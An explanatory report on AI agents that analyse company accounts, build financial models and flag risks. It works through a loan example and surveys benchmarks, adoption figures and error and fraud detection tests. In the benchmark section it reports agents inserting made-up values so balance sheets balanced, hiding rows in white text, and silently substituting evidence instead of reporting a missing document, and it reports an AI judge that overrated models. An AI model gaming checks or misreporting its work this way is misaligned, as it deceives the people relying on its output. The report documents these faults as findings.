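# AI systems that analyse finances and simulate decisions: what they can do, how they fail and how strong the evidence is

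## What do these systems do before a decision is made?

AI systems that analyse finances and simulate decisions are built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text in response to a request. They process a company's accounts, contracts and forecasts, flag risks in them, and estimate the likely effects of a decision, such as taking a loan or cutting a price, before anyone commits to it. The usual customer is a chief financial officer (CFO), the executive responsible for a company's accounts, budgets and borrowing.

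Current systems generally use a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls these steps "chains of thought". They let a model split a hard task into smaller ones, but each answer takes more computing power.

A model on its own takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a company's ledger or run a spreadsheet. An agent can, because it is a model that acts in a loop, using tools such as search, a calculator or a spreadsheet until a task is done. The software that gives the model tools, memory and limits is called the harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, when checks run and when the work stops. The term is recent, and *Externalization in LLM Agents*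 (2026) describes the concept as still consolidating; the safety report uses "scaffolding" for much the same thing. The harness matters as much as the model to a buyer, because one product may give the model the whole annual report, including footnotes, while another with the same model gives it only the pages that a search returned.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a firm wants to borrow 6 million dollars over five years at 8% interest. The lender sets a condition, called a covenant, that the firm's operating cash flow (the cash its everyday business brings in) must be at least 1.25 times its yearly debt payments. The CFO asks an agent whether the firm can afford the loan if business turns bad.

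The agent starts by collecting the draft loan agreement, last year's accounts, recent monthly figures and the budget. From these it extracts the operating cash flow, say 3 million in a normal year, along with the interest rate, the term and the covenant. Extraction involves choices. In CFO Upside's *Can AI Keep Its Time-Saving Promise to CFOs?*, Alyona Mysko, founder of the finance software company Fuelfinance, gave the example of a company that has two revenue figures in two systems and no rule about which one counts. An AI system then goes wrong in the same place a person would.

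The next step is to calculate the equal yearly payment on the loan. For a loan of size P at interest rate r over n years, the payment is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), which here gives 6 × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08^−5), or about 1.50 million. The agent puts the payment into a financial model, a spreadsheet of linked formulas that turns assumptions into forecasts or a valuation. In a normal year, cash flow is 2.00 times the debt payments.

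The agent then tests different scenarios, which are sets of assumptions about the future that the spreadsheet uses to calculate results. In the bad scenario, a fall in sales cuts cash flow to 2 million and the ratio drops to 1.33, still above the lender's minimum of 1.25. A careful agent would flag the thin margin, since a further fall of about 6% in cash flow would break the covenant. But the loan looks safe, and the agent recommends it.

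But suppose the agent missed a footnote in the accounts listing other debt that costs the firm 0.5 million a year.

| Debt in the calculation | Yearly payments | Ratio in a normal year (cash flow 3 million) | Ratio in the bad scenario (cash flow 2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New loan only | 1.50 million | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| New loan and the debt in the footnote | 2.00 million | 1.50 | 1.00 |

With the footnote included, the ratio in the bad scenario is 1.00, which is a breach. The arithmetic was all correct, but an extraction error passed through every later step into the recommendation. Running more cash flow scenarios would not have exposed it, because none of them changed the amount of debt. A normal year would not have revealed much either, since the firm would still pass at 1.50. The safety report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, lists this kind of failure among the weaknesses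 of AI systems, which simple errors can derail during projects with many steps.

With the correct figures, an agent can also suggest alternatives rather than only judge the loan safe or unsafe. With cash flow of 2 million, the covenant allows 1.6 million a year in payments, which leaves 1.1 million for the new loan. That supports borrowing about 4.4 million on the same terms. Alternatively, the firm could borrow the full 6 million and repay it over eight years, for a ratio of about 1.30.

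### Three things that vendors call simulation

Simulation means working out what would follow from a decision under stated assumptions, without making the decision. Vendors use the word for three techniques that differ in where the numbers come from.

The loan example is a written calculation, in which the model writes a spreadsheet or a short program and the computer runs it. Anyone with the file can check the formulas and run it again. Written calculations also suit benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, because the results can be compared with known answers. Apart from a missing input, the typical faults are a wrong formula, a number typed in where a formula should be, and a missing link between assumptions. For instance, when sales fall, customers often pay later too, so a spreadsheet that treats the two as unrelated will understate the damage. Even a correct calculation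 is conditional, because it gives the ratio if cash flow falls to 2 million but not how likely that fall is.

A model can also predict the effect of a decision in words, perhaps without calculating anything. If a CFO asks what a 5% price rise would do to sales, for example, the model might reply that volumes will probably dip and then recover within two quarters. Researchers study a stricter version of this under the name "language world model", which *MLE-World* (2026) defines as a model that predicts the result of an action without executing it. In that paper, the action is running a machine-learning program and the model predicts what the run would print, so a researcher can run the program and check the prediction. A firm that raises its prices can't do the same, because it sees what happened afterwards but not the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

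Predictions in words also tend to miss details specific to one company. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) tests this with business software by comparing three ways to predict which fields in a company's records will change after a given action: a general model that works only from the prompt, a model with extra training on past changes, and an agent that inspects the particular system before it predicts. The prompt-only model has no access to the company's configuration unless someone writes it into the prompt. Similarly, a model asked in words whether the loan is safe may draw on what such loans usually look like, whereas the lender's contract may define "cash flow" in its own way. If the reply includes a probability, the CFO also needs to know the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true.

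The remaining technique is a separate simulator, a program with rules of its own. The language model translates the question into settings, the simulator calculates, and the model explains the result. Pang and Sayama (2026), in *Business World Model*, develop this idea for companies in general. A world model, in AI research, is an internal representation that lets an agent try out actions before taking them; robots and driving systems use them to predict how objects will move. Pang and Sayama's business world model represents customers, products and subscriptions instead. They write it as

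S_{t+1} ~ P(S_{t+1} | S_t, a_t), with a_t ∈ A(S_t)

Here S_t is the state of the business at time t, a_t is an action from A(S_t), the set of actions open to the business in that state, and P gives the probability of each possible next state. P is the difficult part, because a company can set a price but not the number of customers who leave, so the simulator has to contain some rule that connects the two.

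The case study uses data on 965,991 digital subscriptions. The goal, given in ordinary English, was to cut the churn rate (the share of subscribers who leave) among the most frequent 10% of users by at least 0.1 percentage point, without losing more than $20,000 of monthly revenue. Language-model agents turned this into a formal specification. A fixed program then calculated a baseline, applied each of five discounts from 5% to 25% to the chosen subscribers, recalculated their predicted probability of leaving, and marked the discounts that met both conditions. It picked the qualifying discount with the smallest loss of revenue, which was 10%. A 15% discount also qualified but lost more revenue. No language model takes part in the calculation, so the same inputs always give the same answer. The system also returns the program's exact output so that users can check the language model's summary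 against it.

This protects against invented numbers but not against a bad rule. The rule here is a logistic regression, a statistical formula for the probability of a yes-or-no event, which estimates churn from price, length of subscription and two measures of use. If subscribers on cheaper plans left less often in the past, the formula will predict that a discount keeps people. But those subscribers may have differed in other ways, and a price cut may do little to keep the others. The target is also tiny. Cutting churn by 0.1 percentage point across roughly 96,600 subscriptions means about 97 fewer expected departures, and a small error in the formula could cancel that gain. The case study includes no trial on real subscribers, so the 10% discount it recommends is correct within the simulator but untested in practice. Pang and Sayama stress that business has no stable laws like those of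 physics. Their program also returns a single figure for each discount, although their formula calls for a range of possible futures with probabilities.

One product can mix all three techniques in the same answer. The loan payment may come from a spreadsheet, the fall in sales from text the model wrote, and the churn figure from a simulator, but they look alike in the final memo.

### How much authority the system has

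The agent handling the loan request stopped at a recommendation, but a firm could have stopped it earlier or let it go further. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén, the CFO of Aptitude Software, distinguishes four levels of authority: analysing data, making a recommendation, preparing an entry for a person to approve, and acting autonomously. He argues that each carries a different risk and needs different controls.

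For the borrower, analysis would mean calculating the ratio under each scenario. A recommendation would add that the firm should take the loan, or a smaller one. In preparation, the agent would fill in the loan application and draft the accounting entries, and a person would sign. An agent with authority to act would draw down the money. The missed footnote does more harm at each level, because the CFO can still question a wrong figure in an analysis, but once the agent has acted, the firm has 6 million dollars of debt that it may be unable to carry in a bad year.

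Finance chiefs are most cautious about letting AI systems go from preparing an action to carrying it out. Irina Berkon, the CFO of the blockchain company Metallicus, told CFO Upside that an AI system might prepare or initiate a payment request without being able to approve and execute it. Paqvalén wants a human to approve any accounting entry that AI prepares, whatever comes later. How well such approval works in practice is a separate question.

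### How finance teams use them in 2026

Estimates of how many companies use AI differ widely, mostly because the surveys count different things. In the Federal Reserve's (2026) comparison of several US surveys, a Census Bureau survey put adoption at 18% of firms in December 2025, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey put it at 78% that November. The Atlanta figure weights firms by employment, so it approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI, and large employers use it far more.

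The Census data are the broadest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) is based on answers from about 117,000 businesses, with a response rate of around 10%. Among firms that used AI in at least one business function, 45% used it in strategy and business development, second only to sales and marketing. But 57% of adopters used it in three functions or fewer. Use was much higher among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, at 50% to 60%.

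Surveys of finance leaders alone give higher figures. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 183 finance leaders in mid-2025 and found AI in 59% of finance functions, up from 37% in 2023 and 58% in 2024. In a poll of 431 finance leaders, 86% said they were actively using AI tools and 34% had fully integrated agents in financial planning and analysis, according to *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds*, published in June 2026 by WICPA, a Wisconsin accountants' association. The gap between 59% and 86% may reflect growth or a different sample. Only 3% of finance leaders surveyed by the expense software company SAP Concur did not use AI in forecasting and analysis, according to Express Computer's *SAP Concur survey*. SAP Concur sells to finance departments, and "using AI" in such a survey can mean anything from one analyst with a chatbot to an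 agent connected to the ledger.

Simulating decisions is a smaller part of finance AI than headline figures imply. In Gartner's (2026) March survey of 204 finance leaders, 45% of finance AI investments leaned towards productivity and only 20% towards the quality of decisions. IT-Online's *CFOs must stop mistaking finance AI deployment for value creation* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, forecasting and generating insights were among the lowest-rated uses, and 63% of finance organisations found that AI took longer to put in place than expected. Expectations for simulation are also modest. In a survey by the payments news site PYMNTS, nearly one in three CFOs expected agents to have a high impact on live forecasts and "what-if" simulations, and four in ten expected a moderate one.

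Some companies already use these systems for routine finance work. By November 2026 the healthcare company Garner Health, with nearly 750 employees, had four people in accounting and three in financial planning. Its CFO, Jake Shuster, told CFO Upside that the team used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate its bank reconciliations, monthly closes, revised forecasts and dashboards. The software company Prophix is more cautious. Its agents collect input from budget holders, help to explain why results differ from plan, and update forecasts, but the existing financial model still does the calculations and a person approves every action. Prophix's CFO, Aaron Levine, said the biggest gain had come in the repetitive work around the forecast rather than in the forecast's logic. Crosdale (2026), in *PwC, OpenAI Prep AI Treasury Agents*, reported in June that the accounting firm PwC and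 OpenAI were deploying agents for finance work from contracts to forecasts.

ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* reports on a 2026 survey of 270 CFOs by Datarails. Only 5% would give their board an AI-produced financial report that no person had reviewed, and their teams spent 26% of the working week checking AI output. Datarails sells software to finance departments, so it has a commercial interest in the second figure.

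## How accurately do they read accounts and build financial models?

Several benchmarks published or updated in 2026 test how accurately AI systems do the work of junior analysts, finding figures in company reports and building financial models from them. By late November 2026, the best AI models earned about 70% of the marks for questions on company reports and about 77% for building financial models. A smaller share of their work was fully correct.

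### Questions about company filings

*Finance Agent* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about filings, the reports that companies with publicly traded shares must publish. It comes from Vals AI, which specialises in testing AI models on professional work. Version 2 has 927 questions, of which 27 are public and 450 are available under licence. The published scores come only from the other 450, which are kept secret so that developers can't tune their models to them. Every agent works in the same harness with six tools, including a search of the US regulator's database of filings, a calculator and a source of past share prices. An agent scores zero on any question it doesn't finish within two hours.

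In one question, the agent had to work out whether the health insurer Centene owed rebates in 2020 or 2025 and, if not, in which year it came closer to owing them. US health insurers must pay rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premium income on medical care, depending on the type of plan. In 2020, Centene spent $86.3 billion on care, which was 86.2% of its $100.1 billion premium revenue and just above the higher minimum. Its accounts also contain a larger revenue figure of $103.8 billion, which includes fees for services. An agent that used this figure would get 83.1% and might conclude that Centene owed a rebate. The agent in the published example used the right figure and passed every check.

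Vals AI marks each answer against separate checks, weighted by importance. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must contain. Under the main score, called partial credit, an answer gets points for each check it passes but scores zero if it fails a dealbreaker. Suppose a question has one dealbreaker worth 3 points and two lesser checks worth 1 point each. An answer that passes the dealbreaker and one lesser check scores 4 out of 5, or 80%, while an answer that passes only the two lesser checks scores zero. The stricter all-pass score counts only answers that pass every check, so both answers would score zero.

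In the final version 2 results of 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40% partial credit. The best all-pass score was 55.79%, although Vals AI also gives 50.88% in its discussion of the results, apparently left over from an earlier update. In June no model had scored above 58% on partial credit or 46% on all-pass.

If both October figures belong to Gemini 4 Argon, its partly correct answers added only 9.6 points to its total score. Assuming those answers averaged 75%, they made up about 13% of all answers, and another 31% scored zero. So when this model failed, it usually got something essential wrong and only sometimes left out a detail.

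Results also varied widely by type of question. The best scores were 84.8% for analysing earnings reports, 81.8% for general calculations, 52.0% for comparing the valuations of similar companies, 49.8% for analysing past acquisitions and 34.5% for financial modelling. In June the best score in the hardest categories was 23%. Comparing companies is hard partly because the agent has to adjust each one's value for obligations that appear only in footnotes, like the item the agent missed in the loan example. Price affected scores less than the type of question did. Gemini 4 Argon cost $4.38 per question, while GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 57.85% at $0.10.

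Version 2.1 has since replaced version 2. On 25 November, Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), which combines scores from several benchmarks, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.5% on version 2.1, the highest of the 15 models with a published breakdown. That is about 4 points above the October record, but the same models score higher on version 2.1 than on version 2.

| AI model | Finance Agent v2, 29 October 2026 | Finance Agent v2.1, 25 November 2026 |
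|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not listed | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.5% | 60.4% |

With the change of version, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 9 points and drew level with Gemini 4 Argon, which had been almost 7 points ahead. At the previous change, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 64.37%, the top score in May according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), to 51.51% on version 2. That version has harder questions and allows less rounding. A buyer who compares two products on this benchmark therefore needs scores from the same version, and shouldn't read much into a lead of a few points.

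Vals AI has a commercial interest in the benchmark's reputation, since it licenses some of the questions. Its investors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which announced its stake in *Investing in Vals*. Keeping the test questions secret protects them from leaking into training data but also prevents outsiders from checking the questions or the marking. Because Vals AI wants questions with a single correct answer, the benchmark barely tests judgements such as how fast sales will grow.

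### Financial models in Excel

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests whether agents can build a complete Excel workbook from a description of a business situation and a set of source files. Financial experts wrote its 103 tasks, each of which would take a person at least five hours.

The two hardest types of task for most AI models involve standard tools of corporate finance, the discounted cash flow (DCF) model and the leveraged buyout (LBO) model. A DCF model estimates what a company is worth by forecasting its future cash flows and converting each one to its value today. An LBO model estimates what investors would earn if they bought a company mostly with borrowed money and repaid the debt from the company's cash.

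In a discounted cash flow (DCF) model, a small error in one input can change the valuation substantially. If a company will produce $100 million of cash next year, and that amount then grows by 3% a year forever, its value today is 100 / (r − 0.03) million dollars, where r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. The company is worth $2 billion at a rate of 8% and $1.67 billion at 9%, so an error of one percentage point lowers the valuation by a sixth.

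Vals AI sets each task in two ways. In template mode, the agent fills in a prepared workbook, and a program compares the results with an expert's solution cell by cell. In scratch mode, the agent starts with an empty file, and a language model grades the workbook against a list of checks. In both modes, Excel recalculates every formula before grading. Some workbooks must include a switch between a base, an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, and the grading covers all three. This helps to expose workbooks where the agent typed in a result instead of a formula, because a typed number stays the same when the scenario changes.

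On 20 October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.67%, the average of 80.8% in template mode and 72.6% in scratch mode. It scored 87% on summaries of company data but only 70% on DCF and LBO models. Vals AI attributes this difference to the linked calculations in DCF and LBO models, where an error carries into later steps, whereas an error in a summary usually doesn't affect the rest.

In scratch mode, the same model passed 89% of the checks on formulas and 81% of those on presentation, but only 64% of those on numbers. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if an incorrect value in one of those cells makes the result wrong. A reviewer who clicks through a workbook and finds sensible formulas could therefore easily miss the error.

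Version 1.1, which uses a newer AI judge, has replaced this version. On 25 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 1.1 with 77.4%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon at 76.5% each.

These scores are much higher than the 34.5% for financial modelling on Finance Agent v2, but the two tests differ in task and scoring. On Finance Agent, the agent has to find the inputs itself, and failing one dealbreaker reduces its score to zero. The Excel benchmark gives the agent the source files and partial credit for each check it passes. Vals AI warns that high scores represent "substantial but incomplete work", not client-ready workbooks.

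### How one wrong cell spreads

The gap between 89% for formulas and 64% for numbers arises because an error in one figure affects later calculations that use it, as in the loan example. In an example task from SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark whose second version covers business spreadsheets, the agent estimates how many days of stock a company will hold, uses that to forecast its inventories, and then calculates financial ratios and a valuation. A mistake in the first estimate can therefore make the valuation wrong.

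If a result depends on 50 steps, and each is right 99% of the time independently of the others, the probability that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 95% per step, it is about 8%. For a 95% chance of a fully correct result, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

The damage also depends on where the first error falls. If the 50 steps form a single chain, with each result feeding into the next, an error at step 10 makes the last 41 numbers wrong. On average, an agent that performs 99% of the steps correctly gets about 78% of the numbers in the chain right. At 89%, it gets only about 16% right, far below the 64% that Claude Fable 5.1 achieved. The comparison is rough because the checks cover only selected cells, but it suggests that a real workbook contains many shorter chains, so an error in one often leaves the others intact.

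The 60% figure also assumes that errors are independent, but they often share a cause. An agent that opens last year's report by mistake will get dozens of inputs wrong at once, while an agent with the right report may get them all right. At the same overall error rate, this clustering leaves more workbooks entirely correct but puts more errors in the others. With an error rate of 1% per step, the share of perfect workbooks could range from 50%, if no workbook contained more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell in the same few workbooks. Steps also differ in difficulty. Adding up a column is much safer than deciding whether a lease counts as debt, so even if accuracy averages 99% per step, one or two steps may fail far more often.

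The calculation also leaves out corrections. If the agent found and fixed four out of every five errors, its error rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of a fully correct result would rise from 60% to 90%. An agent can find some errors with simple accounting checks. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the cash at the end of one year must equal the cash at the start of the next. The agent can also halve the sales figure, recalculate the workbook and see whether profit, tax and cash all change. If tax stays the same, probably either its link to sales is missing or someone has typed in the tax figure. Vals AI's harness for the Excel benchmark includes a tool that lets agents recalculate as they build.

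These checks test whether the numbers agree with each other, not whether they are correct. If an agent copies revenue from the wrong line of the accounts, the balance sheet can still balance and every formula can still respond to changes, so only a comparison with the source document would catch the error.

### How they compare with human experts

A score of 77% is hard to interpret without a human score beside it. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) compares AI models with finance professionals who did the same work. Its 25 tasks cover five types of financial model. In one task, the agent evaluates a buyout of the video game company Electronic Arts by finding the historical figures in the company's filings, building a leveraged buyout model and writing an investment memo. Experts graded ten of the 25 tasks, spending more than two and a half hours on each.

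| Ten tasks graded by experts | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Lowest score on a task | 67.6% | 49.2% | 35.3% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Outputs that needed a rebuild from scratch | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The experts' average lead of 6.3 points over GPT-5.4 is less secure than it looks. GPT-5.4 beat them on three of the ten tasks, and the lead shrinks to 3.8 points without one task, a forecast for the cloud company Rackspace, where GPT-5.4 scored 49.2% and the expert scored 77.4%. The difference in rebuilds between Opus 4.6 and the experts is much clearer. It also matters more to a firm, because a workbook with a few wrong cells still saves time, while one that an expert has to rebuild saves almost none.

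According to Krumdick and colleagues, both AI models extracted information and explained their reasoning well, but were weak at turning that information into a workbook that someone else could check or update. The models replaced formulas with typed numbers and linked forecasts to the wrong years. One agent built about 88 hidden rows with white text to imitate a table that Excel can produce with a built-in function.

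The agents also undermined the checks that should have caught their mistakes. In several cases, the balance sheet balanced only because the agent had inserted made-up values. A balance check is therefore much more useful if the agent can't edit the cells that feed it, or if a separate program recalculates the totals. Opus 4.6 often inspected its spreadsheets visually before submitting them, but six out of ten still needed a complete rebuild.

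The human experts made different mistakes. Their workbooks worked mechanically, but some of their forecasts were simplistic, for example when they assumed a cost would stay a fixed percentage of sales despite a visible trend.

Newer models, which would probably do better, have replaced both AI systems in the study. On version 1.0 of the Excel Modeling Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation as Opus 4.6, scored 60.15%, more than 16 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Most of FrontierFinance's makers work for Kensho, an AI company, or its owner S&P Global, which sells financial data and software to analysts. They have a commercial interest both in the analysts who do this work and in the AI tools that might take over some of it.

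Bankers judged AI more harshly in a larger study, *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026). Its 100 tasks imitate real requests to junior investment bankers and take a person five hours on average, and up to 21. The agent often has to deliver several files that agree with each other, such as a spreadsheet and a slide presentation. Bankers rated a sample of AI outputs and judged none good enough to send to a boss without changes. Lau and colleagues also set a lower standard, roughly equivalent to work that needs only light edits. The best of the nine models, GPT-5.4, met it on 16% of tasks. Only 2% of its outputs passed every check that the bankers considered critical.

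GPT-5.4 cleared the lower bar in all three of its attempts on 13% of tasks. If every attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, it would have done so on only 0.4%. So the model could do a small group of tasks fairly dependably and failed at most of the others. A firm could in principle find out which of its own tasks the model does dependably and delegate only those.

Handshake AI, which published BankerToolBench, recruits professionals whose work AI developers use to train and test their models. It also designed the benchmark to work as a training environment. The company therefore benefits commercially from evidence that AI models fall short and could improve with more expert data. However, it has released the tasks and grading criteria, so other researchers can check them, which they can't do with Vals AI's secret questions.

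### Whether AI judges mark accurately

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so most of these scores come from AI judges. Finance Agent v2 uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also grades newer models from the same three companies.

FrontierFinance gives reason to be cautious about AI grading. Krumdick and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade AI models' work on all 25 tasks against a detailed list of criteria. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 4.6 83.0%, while human experts gave them 70.9% and 61.8%. The experts graded only ten tasks, so these averages aren't directly comparable, but the researchers also compared the judge's scores with the experts' grades and found that it consistently overrated the models' work. The human experts' own work averaged 77.2%, so someone who saw only the judge's scores for the models could have concluded that they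 were already better than the experts, although the judge might have graded human work generously too. The researchers also found signs that Sonnet 4.6 favoured its own work.

The judge's scores matched the experts' much more closely when it had detailed criteria. The correlation between them rose from 0.20 with only a rough scoring guide to 0.62 with the detailed criteria, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell exactly together.

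The judge in BankerToolBench did better, agreeing with bankers on 88.2% of individual checks, while bankers agreed with each other on 84.6%. One likely reason is that each check has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether earnings per share are within five cents of the correct figure, whereas the FrontierFinance judge had to choose between several levels of quality. The BankerToolBench judge could also open the files, run code on them and consult guidance on banking conventions.

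Agreement on individual checks doesn't guarantee a fair total, though. A task in BankerToolBench has 150 checks on average, so a judge that is right 88.2% of the time gets about 18 of them wrong. These mistakes mostly cancel out if the judge is too strict as often as it is too lenient, but they would add almost 12 percentage points to the score if they were all lenient and the checks had equal weight. Lau and colleagues found that the list of checks misses some of what bankers care about, since even an output that scores above 95% can be unfit to send to a client.

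Vals AI's Excel benchmark depends less on its judge, because half of the score comes from comparing cells with an expert's solution. Version 1.1 replaced the judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, with GPT-6 Luna, which allows a rough test of how much the choice of judge matters. Of the seven models with published scores on both versions, five changed by one point or less, and the other two rose by about 3 and 5 points. The judge marks only the scratch half of the score, so a one-point change in the total corresponds to about two points in that half.

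## Do they flag the right risks?

A system can extract every figure in a set of accounts correctly and still miss problems in them. Flagging risk covers three tasks: finding errors and inconsistencies in accounts, spotting suspicious payments or misleading statements, and warning that a company may default on its debts. Language models do best at finding errors, although many also report errors in correct accounts. The evidence on fraud detection is limited. In the published tests on financial distress, older statistical methods clearly outperformed language models.

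### Missed risks and false alarms

A system can miss a real problem or flag something that is fine. Researchers usually report recall, the share of real problems that the system flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are right.

Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 payments are wrong. A system flags 90% of the wrong payments and 5% of the correct ones. That gives 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right. Correct payments outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate on them produces most of the flags.

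A reviewer then has to check those flags. At ten minutes each, this takes about 98 hours and finds one wrong payment for every 65 minutes of work. That is much better than checking payments at random, where one in 100 is wrong. But more than five out of six flags are false alarms, which tempts the reviewer to clear the next one without looking closely. The 9,415 payments that nobody checks include another ten wrong ones.

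Most systems give each payment a risk score and flag those above a threshold, which the company can adjust. Suppose 100 out of about 10,000 payments are wrong. A stricter threshold might catch only 60 of them but flag just 0.5% of the correct payments. It would raise about 110 flags, more than half of them right, but miss 40 wrong payments, compared with ten under a looser threshold.

The better threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If clearing a flag costs $20, the looser threshold costs $11,700 in review time and the stricter one about $2,200. The looser one catches 30 more wrong payments for the extra $9,500, so it pays off if a missed payment costs more than about $320. It therefore suits a firm worried about large frauds better than one mostly worried about small duplicate invoices. In general, a payment is worth checking if the probability that it is wrong, multiplied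 by the loss if it is, exceeds the cost of the check. The company needs reliable probabilities to apply this rule.

### Errors in company accounts

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models can tell correct accounts from faulty ones. It used simplified accounts of 43 large US companies, with 43 correct sets and 62 sets containing one altered figure. Of the 14 models with complete results, seven, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set as faulty. Two more flagged 41 of the 43 correct sets. The seven had perfect recall, but their precision was 59% only because 59% of the sets contained an error. If 1% did, their precision would be 1%.

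The models' arithmetic was mostly right. GPT-4.1, for example, added Cisco's cash, customer debts and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts had left out the other current assets, which made up the difference. Panda's prompt may have caused some of these false alarms, because it listed relationships to check without warning that items might be missing. Panda also wrote a prompt with that warning but left the comparison across models to later work. More data may also help. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models identified errors effectively when they had historical data as well as the statements, though they struggled to explain the errors fully.

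Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than most in the test, found all 62 errors without a false alarm. But some errors left a clue, such as 534.66 in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model found 79% of the errors, still without false alarms. A conventional program that checked 15 fixed accounting relationships found 52% of the errors with no false alarms. When Panda extended the program to 30 relationships, it found every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts.

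Even zero false alarms on 43 correct sets is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as 8.2% by Panda's estimate. If 1% of accounts contain an error and the model catches 79% of them, every flag would be right with no false alarms, but only about 9% of flags would be right with a false-alarm rate of 8.2%.

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026), human checkers tended to find fewer errors than GPT-4o, but their flags were right more often. The study planted 4,123 errors in 973 Chinese financial documents, such as research reports and contracts. Depending on the type of error, people found 44% to 61% of them, and 83% to 85% of their flags were right. GPT-4o found 52% to 79%, but only 28% to 43% of its flags were right. GPT-4o had an advantage because it had also written the planted errors. But the scoring was strict,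 and a flag on the right sentence counted as wrong if it named the wrong type of error. The tests date from May 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

The most recent test, *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), covers the review of audit work. It uses records for six fictional companies, created using statistics from real audits. Ten AI models each received 45 workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record what they checked and concluded, and had to correct any errors. Other AI models had filled in the workpapers, and 13 of the 45 passed every check before review. After review by Claude Opus 5.5, 28 passed, compared with only 15 after review by GPT-6 Astra.

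All ten reviewers raised the average score, but some workpapers got worse. GPT-6 Astra's weak result may also reflect its medium reasoning effort setting. In a related test, where it filled in the workpapers itself, its pass rate rose from 44% at medium effort to 71% at maximum.

When AI models filled in the workpapers, they passed on average 95% of the time when checking that the list of ledger entries was complete, but only 17% when testing ledger entries for risk. When the evidence for a check was missing, agents sometimes used whatever documents they had instead of reporting that they couldn't do the check. That is a serious fault in a risk reviewer, because a missing document can itself be a warning sign. Huang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for human auditors, and several of the researchers worked for Modus, an audit company that supported the research.

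### Suspicious payments and misleading statements

Fraud detection is harder to test than error detection because nobody has a full list of fraud cases. *Tide* (2026), which describes a program for generating artificial payment data, notes that most money laundering goes undetected and that regulators' definitions of suspicious activity are poor. Laundering is also rare. In the artificial data of *AMLNet* (2025), it accounts for 1,745 of 1,090,173 transactions, or 0.16%. The system in the payments example would flag about 56,000 transactions in that data, and fewer than 3% of them would be laundering.

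There seems to be no good published test of language models on real bank payments. The better evidence concerns older machine-learning methods. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of anti-money-laundering tools, cites a 2020 study at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases.

*AuditCopilot* (2025) compared small language models with two older methods for finding suspicious entries in a company's own ledger, using artificial data. Rules like those auditors use found 90% of the suspicious entries but raised 942 false alarms. An isolation forest, which looks statistically for unusual records, found 98% with a precision of 61%. The best language model, Mistral-8B, matched that recall with a precision of 90%. It raised 12 false alarms and the isolation forest raised 169, but the precision figures imply that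 they found about 108 and 264 suspicious entries respectively, so they were apparently tested on different numbers of cases. The rates are therefore safer to compare than the counts. The language models also depended on the older methods, as they needed both summary statistics and isolation forests for reliable detection.

Misleading statements pose another problem, because each sentence may be true. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 294 misleading passages from company reports, all from cases in which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later took action over the accounts. GPT-5.5 labelled only 4.1% of the passages as misleading, and the best model, a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen, labelled 24.5%.

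This result may overstate the failure, because the models saw only the passage, and a passage that misleads by leaving something out may contain no sign of it. In a separate test with 34 cases, the models also saw the original and corrected figures, and all eight gave the right label at least 97% of the time. But every case in both tests was misleading, so a model that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100% on both, and neither test can measure false alarms.

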